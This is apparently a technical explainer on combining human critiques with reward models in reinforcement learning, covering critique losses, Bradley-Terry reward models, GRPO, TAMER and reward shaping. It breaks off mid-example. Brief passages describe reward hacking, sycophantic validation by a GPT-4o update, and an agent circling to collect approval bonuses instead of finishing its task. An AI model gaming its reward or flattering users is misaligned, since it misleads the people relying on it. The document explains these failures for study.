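# Combining Human Critique with Reward Models in Reinforcement Learning

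## Critiques, rewards and the objective that joins them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error. It acts, receives a number called a reward that scores the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scores higher. A person watching the system can also give a critique, which is a judgement on one particular thing it did, such as a thumbs-down for a bad move in a game or a note that the second paragraph of an answer gets a date wrong. Researchers have trained systems on both signals together since the 2000s, at first in games and simulated control tasks and now mostly in language models. They have to decide where the critique goes in the training procedure and how much weight to give it relative to the reward.

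### States, actions and returns

*Reinforcement Learning Via Practice and Critique Advice* (Judah, Roy and colleagues, 2010) uses a small battle game that illustrates the terms. Five friendly soldiers fight five enemy soldiers in the strategy game Wargus. The state is where the units stand, how much health each has left, and who is attacking whom at a given moment. Every 20 game cycles, the program picks an action for each friendly soldier. There are ten possible actions because a soldier can attack any unit on the map, including those on its own side. The environment reward is the number the game returns. It is positive for damage dealt and negative for damage taken, with a bonus for a kill and a penalty for a death.

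The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, written $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$. The symbol $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers inside the rule. In the battle game they are weights on 27 hand-written features, such as the health of the target. In current work they are the weights of a neural network. A run of play from start to finish is a trajectory, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training looks for the $\theta$ with the highest expected return:

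$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A battle always ends, so $\gamma$ can be 1 there.

*Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) formally defines two more common quantities. The value $V(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ onwards under the current policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from $s$ if the next action is $a$ and the policy is followed after that. The advantage of an action is $Q(s,a) - V(s)$. If a soldier's position has a value of −40, and attacking the weakest enemy from there has an action value of −10, that attack has an advantage of +30. Policy-gradient algorithms, which most language-model training uses, change $\theta$ to make actions with a positive advantage more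 likely and actions with a negative advantage less likely.

The same terms apply to a language model, with some simplification. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) treats the prompt $x$ as the state and the whole answer $y$ as the action. In the standard setup, the answer does not lead to a new state, because the next prompt comes from a dataset, and the model receives one undiscounted reward for the complete answer. A model may therefore write a thousand tokens (the word fragments it produces one at a time) and get back a single number. A critique is attractive here because it can point to the faulty sentence.

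### Reward models and the drift penalty

Some tasks score themselves. A program can compare the final answer to a maths problem with the known solution, for instance. Most requests to a chatbot have no such check, and developers then train a reward model to stand in for one. People read two answers $y_c$ and $y_r$ to the same prompt and choose the better one ($c$ for chosen, $r$ for rejected). The reward model $r_\phi$, usually a language model with an extra layer that outputs one number, learns to score the chosen answer higher. The usual loss comes from the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons:

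$$\mathcal{L}(\phi) = -\log \sigma\big(r_\phi(x, y_c) - r_\phi(x, y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $\sigma$ of the score gap is the predicted probability that a person prefers $y_c$. With no gap, the prediction is 50% and the loss is 0.69. If $y_c$ scores 2 points higher, the prediction is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. Only the gap matters, so a score of 7 has no meaning by itself. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose recipe Lambert calls the foundation of later practice, labelers ranked four to nine answers for each of about 33,000 prompts, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per prompt.

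The policy then trains against this score, with a brake:

$$\max_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\big[r_\phi(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The second term is the drift penalty. It is the average, over answers sampled from the policy, of the log of the ratio between an answer's probability under the policy and its probability under the starting model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Without this penalty, training can push the policy into text that scores well but reads as nonsense. Lambert lists repetition, sudden changes of language and tidy reasoning that ends in wildly wrong answers. This is a form of reward hacking, in which the measured reward rises without any improvement in what it was meant to measure. The optimal policy has a closed form, $\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r_\phi(x,y)/\beta}$, which shows the effect of $\beta$.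 If two answers are equally likely under the starting model and one scores a point higher, the optimal policy makes that answer 2.7 times as likely as the other at $\beta = 1$ and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta = 0.1$.

A generative reward model receives a prompt and two answers, writes a critique of the answers, and ends with a verdict for A or B. The critique comes from the model rather than a person. If training needs a number, it can use the log-probability the model gives to the verdict token, a definition that *Reward Auditor* (2025) sets out. According to *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), writing the critique forces the model to identify what matters in the case at hand, for example that the logic of a piece of code matters more than its comments. The same paper notes that training typically rewards only the correct verdict (an outcome reward),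 not the quality of the critique (a process reward). The outcome reward is a weak check because, with two possible verdicts, a worthless critique still ends in the right one half the time. Lambert adds that generative models tend to score lower than ordinary reward models on reward-model benchmarks.

### From scores to updates: GRPO

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is the algorithm behind much of the recent work. *On the optimization dynamics of RLVR* (2025) calls it the "workhorse" for improving reasoning in language models. For each prompt the current policy writes a group of $G$ answers, each gets a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares each reward with the rest of its group:

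$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose one answer out of four is correct and earns 1 while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so the correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others −0.58 each. A lone success among sixteen would get +3.87. The policy then maximises

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

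where $\pi_{\mathrm{old}}$ is the policy that wrote the group. The clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. With $\varepsilon$ at 0.2, a good answer stops pulling once its probability has risen by 20%. The last term is the drift penalty again, although many implementations set $\beta$ to zero and drop it.

Two properties of GRPO matter for critiques. First, every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so the update reinforces or discourages a sound first half and a flawed second half together. Second, when all answers in a group score the same, all the advantages are zero. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) points out that such a group contributes almost nothing to the update, however many of its answers were wrong. This includes hard prompts where every attempt fails, which is where a learner could most use an explanation that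 the reward doesn't provide.

### What different critiques convey

An action label marks one action in one state as good or bad. In the battle game, users could pause the recording, scroll through it, and label any action available to a soldier, including ones it did not take. A "good" label on an untaken action therefore amounts to an instruction. A "bad" label is much less informative because it rules out one action and leaves nine others possible. Neither label measures how good or bad the action is.

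Approval signals come from a trainer who watches the system live and sends positive or negative feedback, often by pressing a button. The best-known framework for them is TAMER, which fits an approval model to these signals and picks the actions with the highest predicted approval. Each signal evaluates only what the system has just done and doesn't indicate a better alternative. Because the signal is tied to a moment rather than a specific action, TAMER has to spread it over a short window of recent steps in tasks with more than about one step per second.

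A written critique can show where an error is, why it is an error and sometimes how to fix it. It is also the hardest form of feedback to use, because it provides neither a number nor a gradient. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of learning from rewards, describes critiques as more expressive than scalar scores but notes that they need extra processing before some learning algorithms can use them.

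In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) use "critique" only for feedback on past actions and "advice" for telling an agent what to do next ("move left"). By this definition, a "good" label on an action the agent hasn't taken is closer to advice, and so is the part of a written critique that proposes a fix.

The word "critic" causes more confusion than "critique" does. In an actor-critic algorithm, the actor is the policy and the critic is a learned estimate of the value $V(s)$. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains such an estimate, and its successor GRPO replaces it with the group average. This critic predicts returns without using any person's judgement of a particular action. The human critic is the person who gives labels, signals or comments. Recent language-model papers also use "critic" for a model that writes critiques. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for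 Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) uses GRPO to train one, and in one condition rewards it with 1, 0.5 or 0 according to whether the answer got better, stayed about equal or got worse after revision.

### Rich and flawed, poor and flawless

The case for using both signals goes back to *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010), which describes human feedback as "informationally rich yet flawed" and environment reward as "poor yet flawless". In its chess example, a typical reward function gives +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A blunder on move 12 therefore earns the same 0 as a brilliant move, and the learner gets no useful feedback until the game ends. A trainer who knows chess can object at once because they can already predict where the move leads. But trainers also make mistakes, set low standards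 and get bored.

The reward is "flawless" by definition, because it determines, together with the rules of the environment, which policies are optimal. This holds for the task as coded, which may differ from the task the programmer had in mind, though in a game the two are usually close. The experiments of Knox and Stone are consistent with this. In Tetris and in Mountain Car, a task of rocking an underpowered car up a hill, agents that learned only from human approval were far ahead early on, but many reward-driven agents later overtook them.

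For language models the contrast is weaker, because the reward model is itself a guess at human judgement. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes the learned reward as a surrogate for the true one. It also notes that the reward model is trained to explain comparisons but then used to train a policy, and that the result of this mismatch may be suboptimal. Wu adds the risks of overfitting, bias and reward hacking. As an example of what can follow, Lambert cites the April 2025 update of GPT-4o, after which the model validated a user who claimed to be a god and a prophet. Preference data that puts too much weight on being supportive can reinforce such behaviour.

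A reward model therefore conveys little information and is also flawed, which changes how it should be combined with human critique. Knox and Stone required the influence of human feedback to fade over time so that the set of optimal policies would stay unchanged. That makes sense when the reward defines the goal, but if the reward is only another estimate of what people want, fading out the critiques leaves the reward model's errors uncorrected. Tasks with checkable answers are closer to the case where the reward defines the goal, though a correct final answer can still hide bad reasoning.

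### One objective for both

Judah and colleagues wrote the combination in a form general enough to serve as a reference point:

$$J_\lambda(\theta) = \lambda\, U(\theta) - (1-\lambda)\, L(\theta), \qquad 0 \le \lambda \le 1$$

$U$ is the estimated expected return, and $L$ is a loss that grows as the policy disagrees more with the critiques. In the simplest case, $L$ is $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ for an action a person marked as good. This loss is zero when the policy is certain to take that action. At $\lambda = 1$ the learner ignores the critiques, and at $\lambda = 0$ it ignores the reward and does plain supervised learning.

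Many later papers leave the reward term alone and add a critique term with a weight $w$. For any $\lambda$ above 0 the two forms have the same solution. Divide by $\lambda$:

$$\frac{J_\lambda(\theta)}{\lambda} = U(\theta) - w\,L(\theta), \qquad w = \frac{1-\lambda}{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda = \frac{1}{1+w}$$

Dividing a function by a positive constant does not change where its maximum is, so the same $\theta$ maximizes both. A $\lambda$ of 0.9 corresponds to a $w$ of about 0.11, a $\lambda$ of 0.5 to a $w$ of 1, and a $\lambda$ of 0.1 to a $w$ of 9. No finite $w$ matches $\lambda = 0$.

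The two forms have the same optimum but can behave differently during training. The gradient of $J_\lambda$ is $\lambda$ times the gradient of the other form, so plain gradient ascent takes smaller steps unless the learning rate is raised to match. A drift penalty outside the bracket also needs rescaling, from $\beta$ to $\beta/\lambda$. If the critique enters as part of the reward under GRPO, the issue disappears, because dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels any common factor. Setting $\lambda = 0.5$ does not give $U$ and $L$ equal influence, because they can have different scales. In the battle game, $U$ is in hit points and can run into the hundreds, while $L$ is a sum of logarithms that grows with the number of labelled states. The right weight depends on those scales and on the quality of the critiques, so researchers usually search for it or anneal it, lowering it gradually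 during training.

The formula gives critiques a term of their own, but they can also act through $U$, or through the data the policy learns from. The places where a critique can enter are:

- the policy's loss, as the term $L$;
- the reward or the choice of action, for example through an approval model;
- the training of the reward model, as in *EnGRICH* (2026), which uses critiques from humans to improve a generative reward model;
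- the revised answers that a model writes in response to a critique and then learns from.

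## Adding a critique loss to the policy's objective

The most direct way to use a critique is to train the policy on it and the reward in the same optimisation. Judah and colleagues did this by maximising $\lambda U(\theta) - (1-\lambda)L(\theta)$, where the main difficulty is defining the two terms. $U$ has to estimate how well a policy would play, using battles that other policies fought. $L$ has to turn a few "good" and "bad" marks into a penalty that reflects no more than the user meant.

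### Marking and practising

Training alternates between two stages. In the critique stage, the user marks actions as good or bad in a recorded battle played with the current policy. Judah and colleagues chose recordings because Wargus is fast and five soldiers act at once, so a person can hardly comment on each move live or demonstrate good play by taking the controls. The user decides which states to mark, and may mark several actions in one state or only bad ones. Each marked state $s_i$ has a set of good actions $c_i^+$ and a set of bad actions $c_i^-$, either of which can be empty.

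In the practice stage, the agent fights ten more battles by itself. It uses the current policy with probability 0.8, and otherwise a flattened version that tries unlikely actions more often. An optimiser then fits $\theta$ to all the battles and marks collected so far, once for each of 11 values of $\lambda$. The agent keeps the policy that does best in test battles. The five soldiers share one policy, so a mark on one soldier's action changes how all of them fight.

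Barto and Dietterich, in *Reinforcement Learning and its Relationship to Supervised Learning*, explain why learning without practice is risky when one decision leads to the next. Suppose a program learns to steer by copying a good driver. If a small mistake takes its right wheels off the road, it has no example of how to recover, because the driver never left the road. It may then crash, even if its steering is 99.99% correct on the states the driver visited. Marking the policy's own battles reduces this problem, because the user sees the agent's mistakes and can mark the states that follow them. But every new fit can lead the soldiers into states that nobody has marked, where only practice provides information.

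### Estimating the return from old battles

It would be slow to fight new battles for every candidate $\theta$ the optimiser considers. $U$ reuses the recorded ones instead, and gives each battle a weight according to how likely the candidate policy is to produce it:

$$U(\theta) = \frac{\sum_j \rho_j R_j}{\sum_j \rho_j}, \qquad \rho_j = \frac{p_\theta(T_j)}{p_{\theta_j}(T_j)} = \prod_t \frac{\pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t)}{\pi_{\theta_j}(a_t \mid s_t)}$$

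$R_j$ is the return of battle $T_j$, and $\theta_j$ is the policy that generated it. The probability of a battle also depends on how the game responds to each action, but those factors are the same for both policies and cancel, so the agent needs no model of the game. The ratio $\rho$ is the GRPO ratio multiplied over a whole battle.

For example, two recorded battles might be a win worth +50 and a loss worth −100, which average −25. If a candidate policy is four times as likely as the old one to produce the win and half as likely to produce the loss, the weights are 4 and 0.5, and $U$ is $(200 - 50)/4.5 \approx 33$.

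Judah and colleagues mistakenly call this estimate unbiased. The unbiased version divides by the number of battles, whereas the formula above divides by the sum of the weights. *Learning from Scarce Experience* (Peshkin and Shelton, 2002), which the 2010 paper cites for the method, notes that normalising in this way lowers the variance but adds bias. With a single recorded battle, for example, the weight cancels and $U$ equals $R_1$ for every $\theta$, so the estimate reflects the old policy whatever the new one would do. More generally, according to *Policy Improvement for POMDPs Using Normalized Importance Sampling* (Shelton, 2001), the estimate is biased towards the returns of the policies already tried. It is still consistent, meaning that it converges on the true value as battles accumulate, and the bias in the estimated difference between two policies shrinks in inverse proportion to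 the number of battles.

The normalised version is still a sensible choice. In the example above, the unbiased estimate is $(200-50)/2 = 75$, which is higher than the return of either battle. Longer battles make this worse, since a candidate that makes each of 100 recorded decisions 5% more likely gives that battle a weight of 131. Dividing by the sum of the weights keeps $U$ between the worst and best recorded returns, but it weakens the reward signal early in training. With one battle, $U$ is flat, so the marks alone determine $\theta$ for any $\lambda$ below 1.

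### From marks to a loss

Judah and colleagues assume that in each state $s$ the user has in mind a set of actions $O(s)$ that are equally good and better than all the others. If users listed the whole set, the policy could be trained to have a high probability, $\pi_\theta(O(s) \mid s)$, of choosing any action in it, no matter which. They call this any-label learning.

In practice, users mark the move that annoyed them as bad, perhaps mark one better move as good, and go on. So the marks are only partial evidence about $O(s)$, and some of them are wrong. The paper models this with three numbers:

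$$\Pr(a \in O(s)) = \begin{cases} 1-\varepsilon^{+} & \text{if the user marked } a \text{ good} \\ \varepsilon^{-} & \text{if the user marked } a \text{ bad} \\ \delta & \text{if the user left } a \text{ unmarked} \end{cases}$$

Here $\varepsilon^+$ and $\varepsilon^-$ are the error rates of good and bad marks, and $\delta$ is the prior probability that an unmarked action is good. The loss for a state is the negative logarithm of the expected value of $\pi_\theta(O(s) \mid s)$ under this model.

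With ten actions there are 1,024 possible sets, and averaging over all of them for every marked state would be impractical for larger action sets. Fortunately the probability of a set is a sum over its actions, so each action can contribute separately. It adds its own probability under the policy, multiplied by its chance of belonging to $O(s)$:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\pi_\theta(O)\big] = (1-\varepsilon^+)\,\pi(c^+) + \varepsilon^-\,\pi(c^-) + \delta\,\big(1 - \pi(c^+) - \pi(c^-)\big)$$

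where $\pi(c^+)$ and $\pi(c^-)$ are the total probabilities the policy gives to the good and bad marks. Collecting terms and summing over the marked states gives the paper's closed form:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log\Big(\delta + (1-\varepsilon^+-\delta)\,\pi(c_i^+) + (\varepsilon^- - \delta)\,\pi(c_i^-)\Big)$$

The paper also assumes that, given the marks, each action belongs to $O(s)$ independently of the others, but this step doesn't need that assumption. The formula is the same even if a user's good actions come in groups, such as every attack on a wounded enemy, as long as the probability that each action belongs to $O(s)$ is correct.

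For the experiments, Judah and colleagues set both error rates to zero and $\delta$ to 0.5. The expression inside the logarithm becomes $\tfrac12\big(1 + \pi(c^+) - \pi(c^-)\big)$, and the loss for one state is

$$-\log\big(1 + \pi(c^+) - \pi(c^-)\big) + \log 2$$

The paper omits the minus sign in this special case, although its general formula has the correct sign. The omission must be a mistake, because minimising the printed version would move probability from the good actions to the bad ones.

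Suppose a state has four actions, each with probability 0.25, and the user marks one good and one bad. The two marks cancel inside the logarithm, so the loss is $\log 2 = 0.693$. If training moves the policy to 0.7 on the good action and 0.1 on the bad one, the loss falls to $-\log 1.6 + 0.693 = 0.223$. This equals $-\log 0.8$, where 0.8 is the policy's expected chance of choosing an action the user would approve of. The good action contributes 0.7, the bad one contributes nothing, and the two unmarked actions contribute half of their combined probability of 0.2.

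The loss can penalize taking the action marked bad much more than never taking the one marked good. A policy that takes neither action has a loss of 0.693. A policy that takes the bad action 99% of the time, and otherwise an unmarked one, has a loss of 5.3, and the loss grows without limit as the probability of the bad action approaches 1. A strong reward can therefore override a mistaken "good" mark much more easily than a mistaken "bad" one. A non-zero error rate for bad marks would cap the loss, for example at 3.0 when $\varepsilon^-$ is 0.05.

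### Why the marked actions are not the full set

A simpler loss would treat the actions marked good as the whole of $O(s)$. Setting both error rates and $\delta$ to zero in the formula gives this loss, $-\log \pi(c^+)$. It fails in any state where the user marked only bad actions, because $\pi(c^+)$ is then zero and the loss is infinite whatever the policy does.

The simple loss also causes trouble when several actions are equally good, as Judah and colleagues point out. For example, attacking enemy A and attacking enemy B might work equally well in two nearly identical battle states, and the user might mark A as good in the first and B in the second. If the 27 features have the same values in both states, the policy has to give the same probabilities in both. A policy that attacks A 99% of the time and B 1% of the time plays well, but its simple loss over the two states is 4.6, against 1.4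 for a policy that splits its attacks evenly. The optimiser will therefore strongly favour an even split, even though the user never asked for one. That could make the policy fight worse, since concentrating attacks on one enemy may be better than spreading them.

With $\delta = 0.5$, the two policies have losses of 0.69 and 0.58. The even split still does slightly better, but the gap is small enough that results from the practice battles can determine which policy is favored.

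The right $\delta$ depends on the task. In a game where nearly every move is a blunder, an unmarked action is probably bad, and with a low $\delta$ a single good mark carries more information. Judah and colleagues suggest that these parameters can capture how many good actions a domain typically has and how often its users mislabel actions, though they used only one setting in their experiments.

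### A forerunner: supervised actor-critic learning

Judah and colleagues compare their objective with an earlier method in which a supervisor supplies the correct action instead of judging the learner's. Rosenstein and Barto (2004), in *Reinforcement Learning With Supervision by a Stable Controller*, used it to teach robot arms to move with less effort. At each step the actor proposes a joint velocity $a_A$, random noise turns it into an exploratory velocity $a_E$, and the supervisor proposes $a_S$. The arm executes the blend $\lambda a_E + (1-\lambda) a_S$. The critic, a learned value estimate, then computes the error $d = r + \gamma V(s') - V(s)$, which is positive when the step went better than expected. The actor's parameters change by

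$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\big[\lambda\, d\,(a_E - a_A) + (1-\lambda)(a_S - a_A)\big]\nabla_\theta \pi_\theta(s)$$

where $\alpha$ is the step size and $\pi_\theta(s)$ is the velocity the actor chooses. (The paper writes $k$ for $\lambda$.) The second term in the bracket comes from the gradient of a squared error between the actor's and the supervisor's actions, so it does the same job as $L$.

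Suppose the actor outputs 0.1, the noise changes it to 0.2, the supervisor proposes 0.5, and $d$ is 2. At $\lambda = 0.25$, the reward contributes 0.05 to the bracket and the supervisor contributes 0.30. At $\lambda = 0.75$, the reward contributes 0.15 and the supervisor 0.10.

In this method, $\lambda$ controls both the learning and the arm, and it varies by state. It starts at zero everywhere, rises in states the arm visits often, and slowly falls again where visits are rare. The supervisor therefore takes over whenever the arm enters unfamiliar states. The 2010 objective uses one $\lambda$ for all states, and its users never control the soldiers.

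Two earlier designs multiplied the supervisor's term by $d$ as well, so how much the actor learned from the supervisor depended on the reward signal. Rosenstein and Barto argue against this unless one trusts the critic more than the supervisor. Early in training the value estimate is poor, and a wrongly negative $d$ would push the actor away from good advice. When $d$ is close to zero, the actor would learn almost nothing from the supervisor.

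The supervisor in the 2004 experiments was a hand-written controller that moved the arm straight to its goal, which is fast but wastes effort. In simulation, the supervisor alone used 258 newton-metre-seconds of effort, while two example runs used 229 and 228 after 5,000 trials of learning. A real arm with seven joints got worse for the first 10 to 20 trials, because the untrained actor output hardly any movement and diluted the supervisor's commands. After 120 trials, it used about 20% less effort than the supervisor alone, though its movements took slightly longer. Combining the signals therefore improved on the supervisor, which copying it could not have done.

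In a preliminary demonstration in *Supervised Learning Combined with an Actor-Critic Architecture* (Rosenstein and Barto, 2002), a human supervisor used a mouse to guide a simulated robot that had to put a peg into one of several slots. After 5 to 10 trials the actor could propose useful movements, but it had no information about which slot was the target, so the supervisor still had to nudge it towards the right one. Rosenstein and Barto warn that supervisor input "can quickly undo any progress" that reinforcement learning has made. Their update rule keeps no record of past practice beyond the current parameters and value estimate, so a run of corrections can overwrite what the actor has learned. Judah and colleagues refit the policy to every stored battle and every mark each time, which should make a single correction less disruptive.

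### A 2026 relative: losses from written labels

*Language-Critique Imitation Learning from Suboptimal Demonstrations* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computes the critique loss from sentences instead of good and bad marks. The method imitates recorded demonstrations without practising the task, so an imitation loss replaces $U$ and the objective includes no environment reward. A hand-designed program, rather than a person, generated the critiques from features such as the distance to an object and the state of the gripper.

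Each label covers how far the task has progressed, whether the action is good, and how the movement should change ("you should yaw toward the left softly", for instance). The training data consist of a small set of expert demonstrations and a larger set that also includes poor and random behaviour. The method works in three steps:

1. The program writes a label for every state and action in both sets.
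2. A small language model, the captioner, learns to predict the label from the state and action. Its weights are then frozen.
3. In each expert state, the policy proposes an action $\hat a$. The captioner computes how probable the expert's label $l$ would be if the policy's action had been taken.

The loss compares that probability with the one for the expert's own action $a^E$:

$$L_{\text{lang}} = \max\Big(0,\ \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(l, s, \hat a)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(l, s, a^E)\big]\Big)$$

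where $\ell$ is the average negative log-probability per token of the label. If the captioner gives the expert's label an average token probability of 0.9 with the expert's action and 0.6 with the policy's, the loss is $0.51 - 0.11 = 0.41$. The captioner is differentiable, so the gradient runs back through it to the action and shows the policy which change of movement would make the expert's label more likely. The full objective is to minimise $L_{\text{imit}} + w L_{\text{lang}}$, where $L_{\text{imit}}$ is the squared distance between the policy's action and the expert's. In most tasks $w$ was 0.01, and values of 1 or more made this policy worse.

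To test whether the language mattered, Yang and colleagues built a scalar version, replacing the captioner with a reward model that predicts one number for each state and action. They penalised the policy when the predicted reward for its action was further from the expert's reward label than the predicted reward for the expert's action was. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts over five training runs.

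| Task | Imitation only | With scalar loss | With language loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maze (reach a goal) | 79.6 | 79.6 | 81.6 |
| Parking (park a car) | 96.4 | 96.8 | 96.8 |
| Sweep (push a block sideways) | 76.0 | 88.4 | 90.0 |
| Box-close (put a lid on a box) | 54.8 | 63.6 | 80.4 |
| BlockPush (push two blocks to targets) | 34.4 | 38.8 | 47.2 |
| PegInsert (put a peg in a hole) | 66.4 | 63.6 | 67.2 |
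| Hammer (drive a nail with a robot hand) | 96.0 | 90.0 | 99.2 |
| Relocate (move a ball with a robot hand) | 70.8 | 65.6 | 71.2 |

The language loss matched or beat the scalar loss on every task. The gap was 17 percentage points on Box-close, 9 on Hammer and 8 on BlockPush. On Maze, Parking and Sweep it was at most 2 points, well within the variation between runs. The scalar loss did worse than plain imitation on three tasks.

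It is less clear that the benefit comes from the sentences themselves. Yang and colleagues also tested a version that stored the same three kinds of information as category codes instead of sentences. On Box-close, where language had its biggest lead over the scalar, the codes reached 82.0%, slightly above the sentences. On Hammer they reached only 75.6%. So on Box-close the benefit seems to come from having several separate judgements instead of one number, while on Hammer the language version had some further advantage. The language and scalar versions also differ in more than the form of the label, because the captioner is a pretrained language model with 135 million parameters and the reward model is a small network trained from scratch.

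Label accuracy mattered. When the researchers shuffled the labels among the recorded actions on Box-close, the success rate fell to 55.6%, about the same as with imitation alone. Using labels from o4-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, with the same captioner gave a success rate of 55.2%. Those labels matched the program's movement guidance only 18.8% of the time.

The captioner also needed examples of bad behaviour in its training data. When trained only on expert demonstrations, it raised Box-close success to just 59.2%, because it had never learned which sentences go with a poor action. The policy, however, trains only in states that the expert visited. It can learn there that a different movement would have been worse, but its training data doesn't show where its own mistakes lead. This is the weakness in Barto and Dietterich's driving example and the reason Judah and colleagues kept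 a practice term.

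## Adding predicted human approval to rewards, values or action choice

A critique loss applies only in states a person has marked. A learner can also use the person's signals to train an approval model, written $\hat H(s,a)$, which predicts what they would approve of in any state and can still be used after they have left. TAMER ignores the environment reward and chooses actions using predicted approval alone. Later methods add the prediction to the reward or the learned action values, or use it to influence the choice of action.

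### How TAMER learns

TAMER turns each of the trainer's key presses into a number $h$, such as +1 for approval or −1 for disapproval. In the early experiments the approval model is a weighted sum of features, $\hat H(s,a) = v \cdot f(s,a)$, and each press adjusts the weights $v$:

$$v \leftarrow v + \alpha\,\big(h - \hat H(s,a)\big)\,f(s,a)$$

This is ordinary regression with step size $\alpha$. If the model predicts 0.2 and the trainer presses +1, the error is 0.8, and predicted approval rises for that action and for others with similar features. The model doesn't change when the trainer presses nothing, since the trainer may just be distracted.

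In the Mountain Car experiment in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement* (Knox and Stone, 2009), the car acts about every 150 milliseconds. The program assumes that each feedback press refers to a moment 0.2 to 0.6 seconds earlier, with every moment in that window equally likely, and divides credit among recent actions accordingly. If the press comes just as an action ends, that action gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The regression then uses the average of their features, weighted by credit.

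The agent does no long-term planning, because *TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008) assumes that the trainer has considered each action's consequences. In Mountain Car, for instance, a trainer can approve the first move backwards, away from the goal, because it helps the car gain speed. The agent also rarely needs random exploration. If it repeats a bad action, the trainer keeps disapproving until the agent predicts more approval for another action.

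Agents trained by people started ahead of reward-driven agents but later lost that lead, most clearly in Tetris. Nine people trained Tetris agents that cleared an average of 66 lines per game by the third game. The strongest program in the comparison, which evolved its policy from game scores, learned nothing until game 500 but cleared 586,000 lines per game after 3,000 games. In Mountain Car, agents trained by 19 people were ahead of a well-tuned reward-driven agent for the first five episodes and about level with it afterwards.

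Most of the Tetris trainers stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the agent further. Its policy was fixed from then on, and without a reward it could not learn that another move clears more lines than the one its trainer liked. Knox and Stone also expected trainers to raise their standards as the agent improves, which would make early and late feedback on the same action inconsistent.

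### Eight ways to add the reward

An obvious remedy is to let a person train the agent first and a reward-driven learner take over. Knox and Stone tried this in 2010 with a finished approval model that no longer changed. They gave it to SARSA, an algorithm that learns action values. After each step, SARSA computes the error

$$\delta = r + \gamma\,Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)$$

where $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and moves $Q(s,a)$ a little in the direction of $\delta$. Apart from some random exploration, it picks the action with the highest $Q$. Four of the eight combinations they tried were largely successful, and Knox and Stone (2012), in *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward*, later named them:

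| Method | Formula | Where approval acts |
|---|---|---|
| Reward shaping | $r' = r + w\hat H(s,a)$ | the error $\delta$ |
| Q augmentation | $Q' = Q(s,a) + w\hat H(s,a)$ | the error $\delta$ and the choice of action |
| Action biasing | $a = \arg\max_a\,[Q(s,a) + w\hat H(s,a)]$ | the choice of action |
| Control sharing | with probability $p$, $a = \arg\max_a \hat H(s,a)$; otherwise SARSA chooses | the choice of action |

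In all of them except Q augmentation, the weight or probability shrinks after every episode.

Suppose the car can push left, coast or push right, with action values of −60, −58 and −65. SARSA alone would coast. The approval model predicts 0.5, −0.2 and −0.6, and $w$ is 10. Action biasing compares −55, −60 and −71, so the car pushes left. The step costs 1, and the next action has a value of −57 and a predicted approval of 0.4. With no discounting, the three methods that use $w$ would learn different things from this same step:

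- Action biasing leaves the error as it was, at $-1 - 57 + 60 = +2$.
- Reward shaping adds 5 to the reward, so the error is +7.
- Q augmentation adds 4 to the next value and 5 to the current one, so the error is +1.

In Q augmentation, if $Q$ is a table with one entry per state and action, the sum $Q + w\hat H$ changes exactly as SARSA's own values would if they had started out higher by $w\hat H$. In that case, the human model provides initial values that experience gradually corrects, so $w$ doesn't have to decrease over time.

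The four less successful methods were to add $\hat H$ to the features from which $Q$ is computed, to train $Q$ to match a multiple of $\hat H$ before learning began, to give the agent an extra action meaning "do what TAMER would do", and to give a bonus for moving to states where the best available action has high predicted approval. The first three change the value model at the start, but Knox and Stone used SARSA settings tuned for the original model with every method, which they suggest may explain the poor results. The extra feature is also a problem because a single update to its weight changes the value of every action in every state. The state bonus neither helped nor hurt much. Approval seems to indicate which action is better in a given state, and a bonus that depends only on the state discards that information.

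### Circling for praise

In the Mountain Car example, reward shaping changed the reward per step from −1 to +4. An agent that can keep collecting this reward has an incentive never to reach the goal.

Two states are enough to show the problem. The agent starts in A, where it can leave for a reward of 10, which ends the episode, or walk to B for nothing. From B it can only walk back to A, also for nothing. With a discount factor of 0.9, leaving at once is worth 10 and walking back and forth forever is worth 0. Now a trainer approves of the walk from B to A, since it brings the agent back to the exit, and gives no signal for the walk from A to B. If the approval adds a constant bonus of 3, the endless loop is worth

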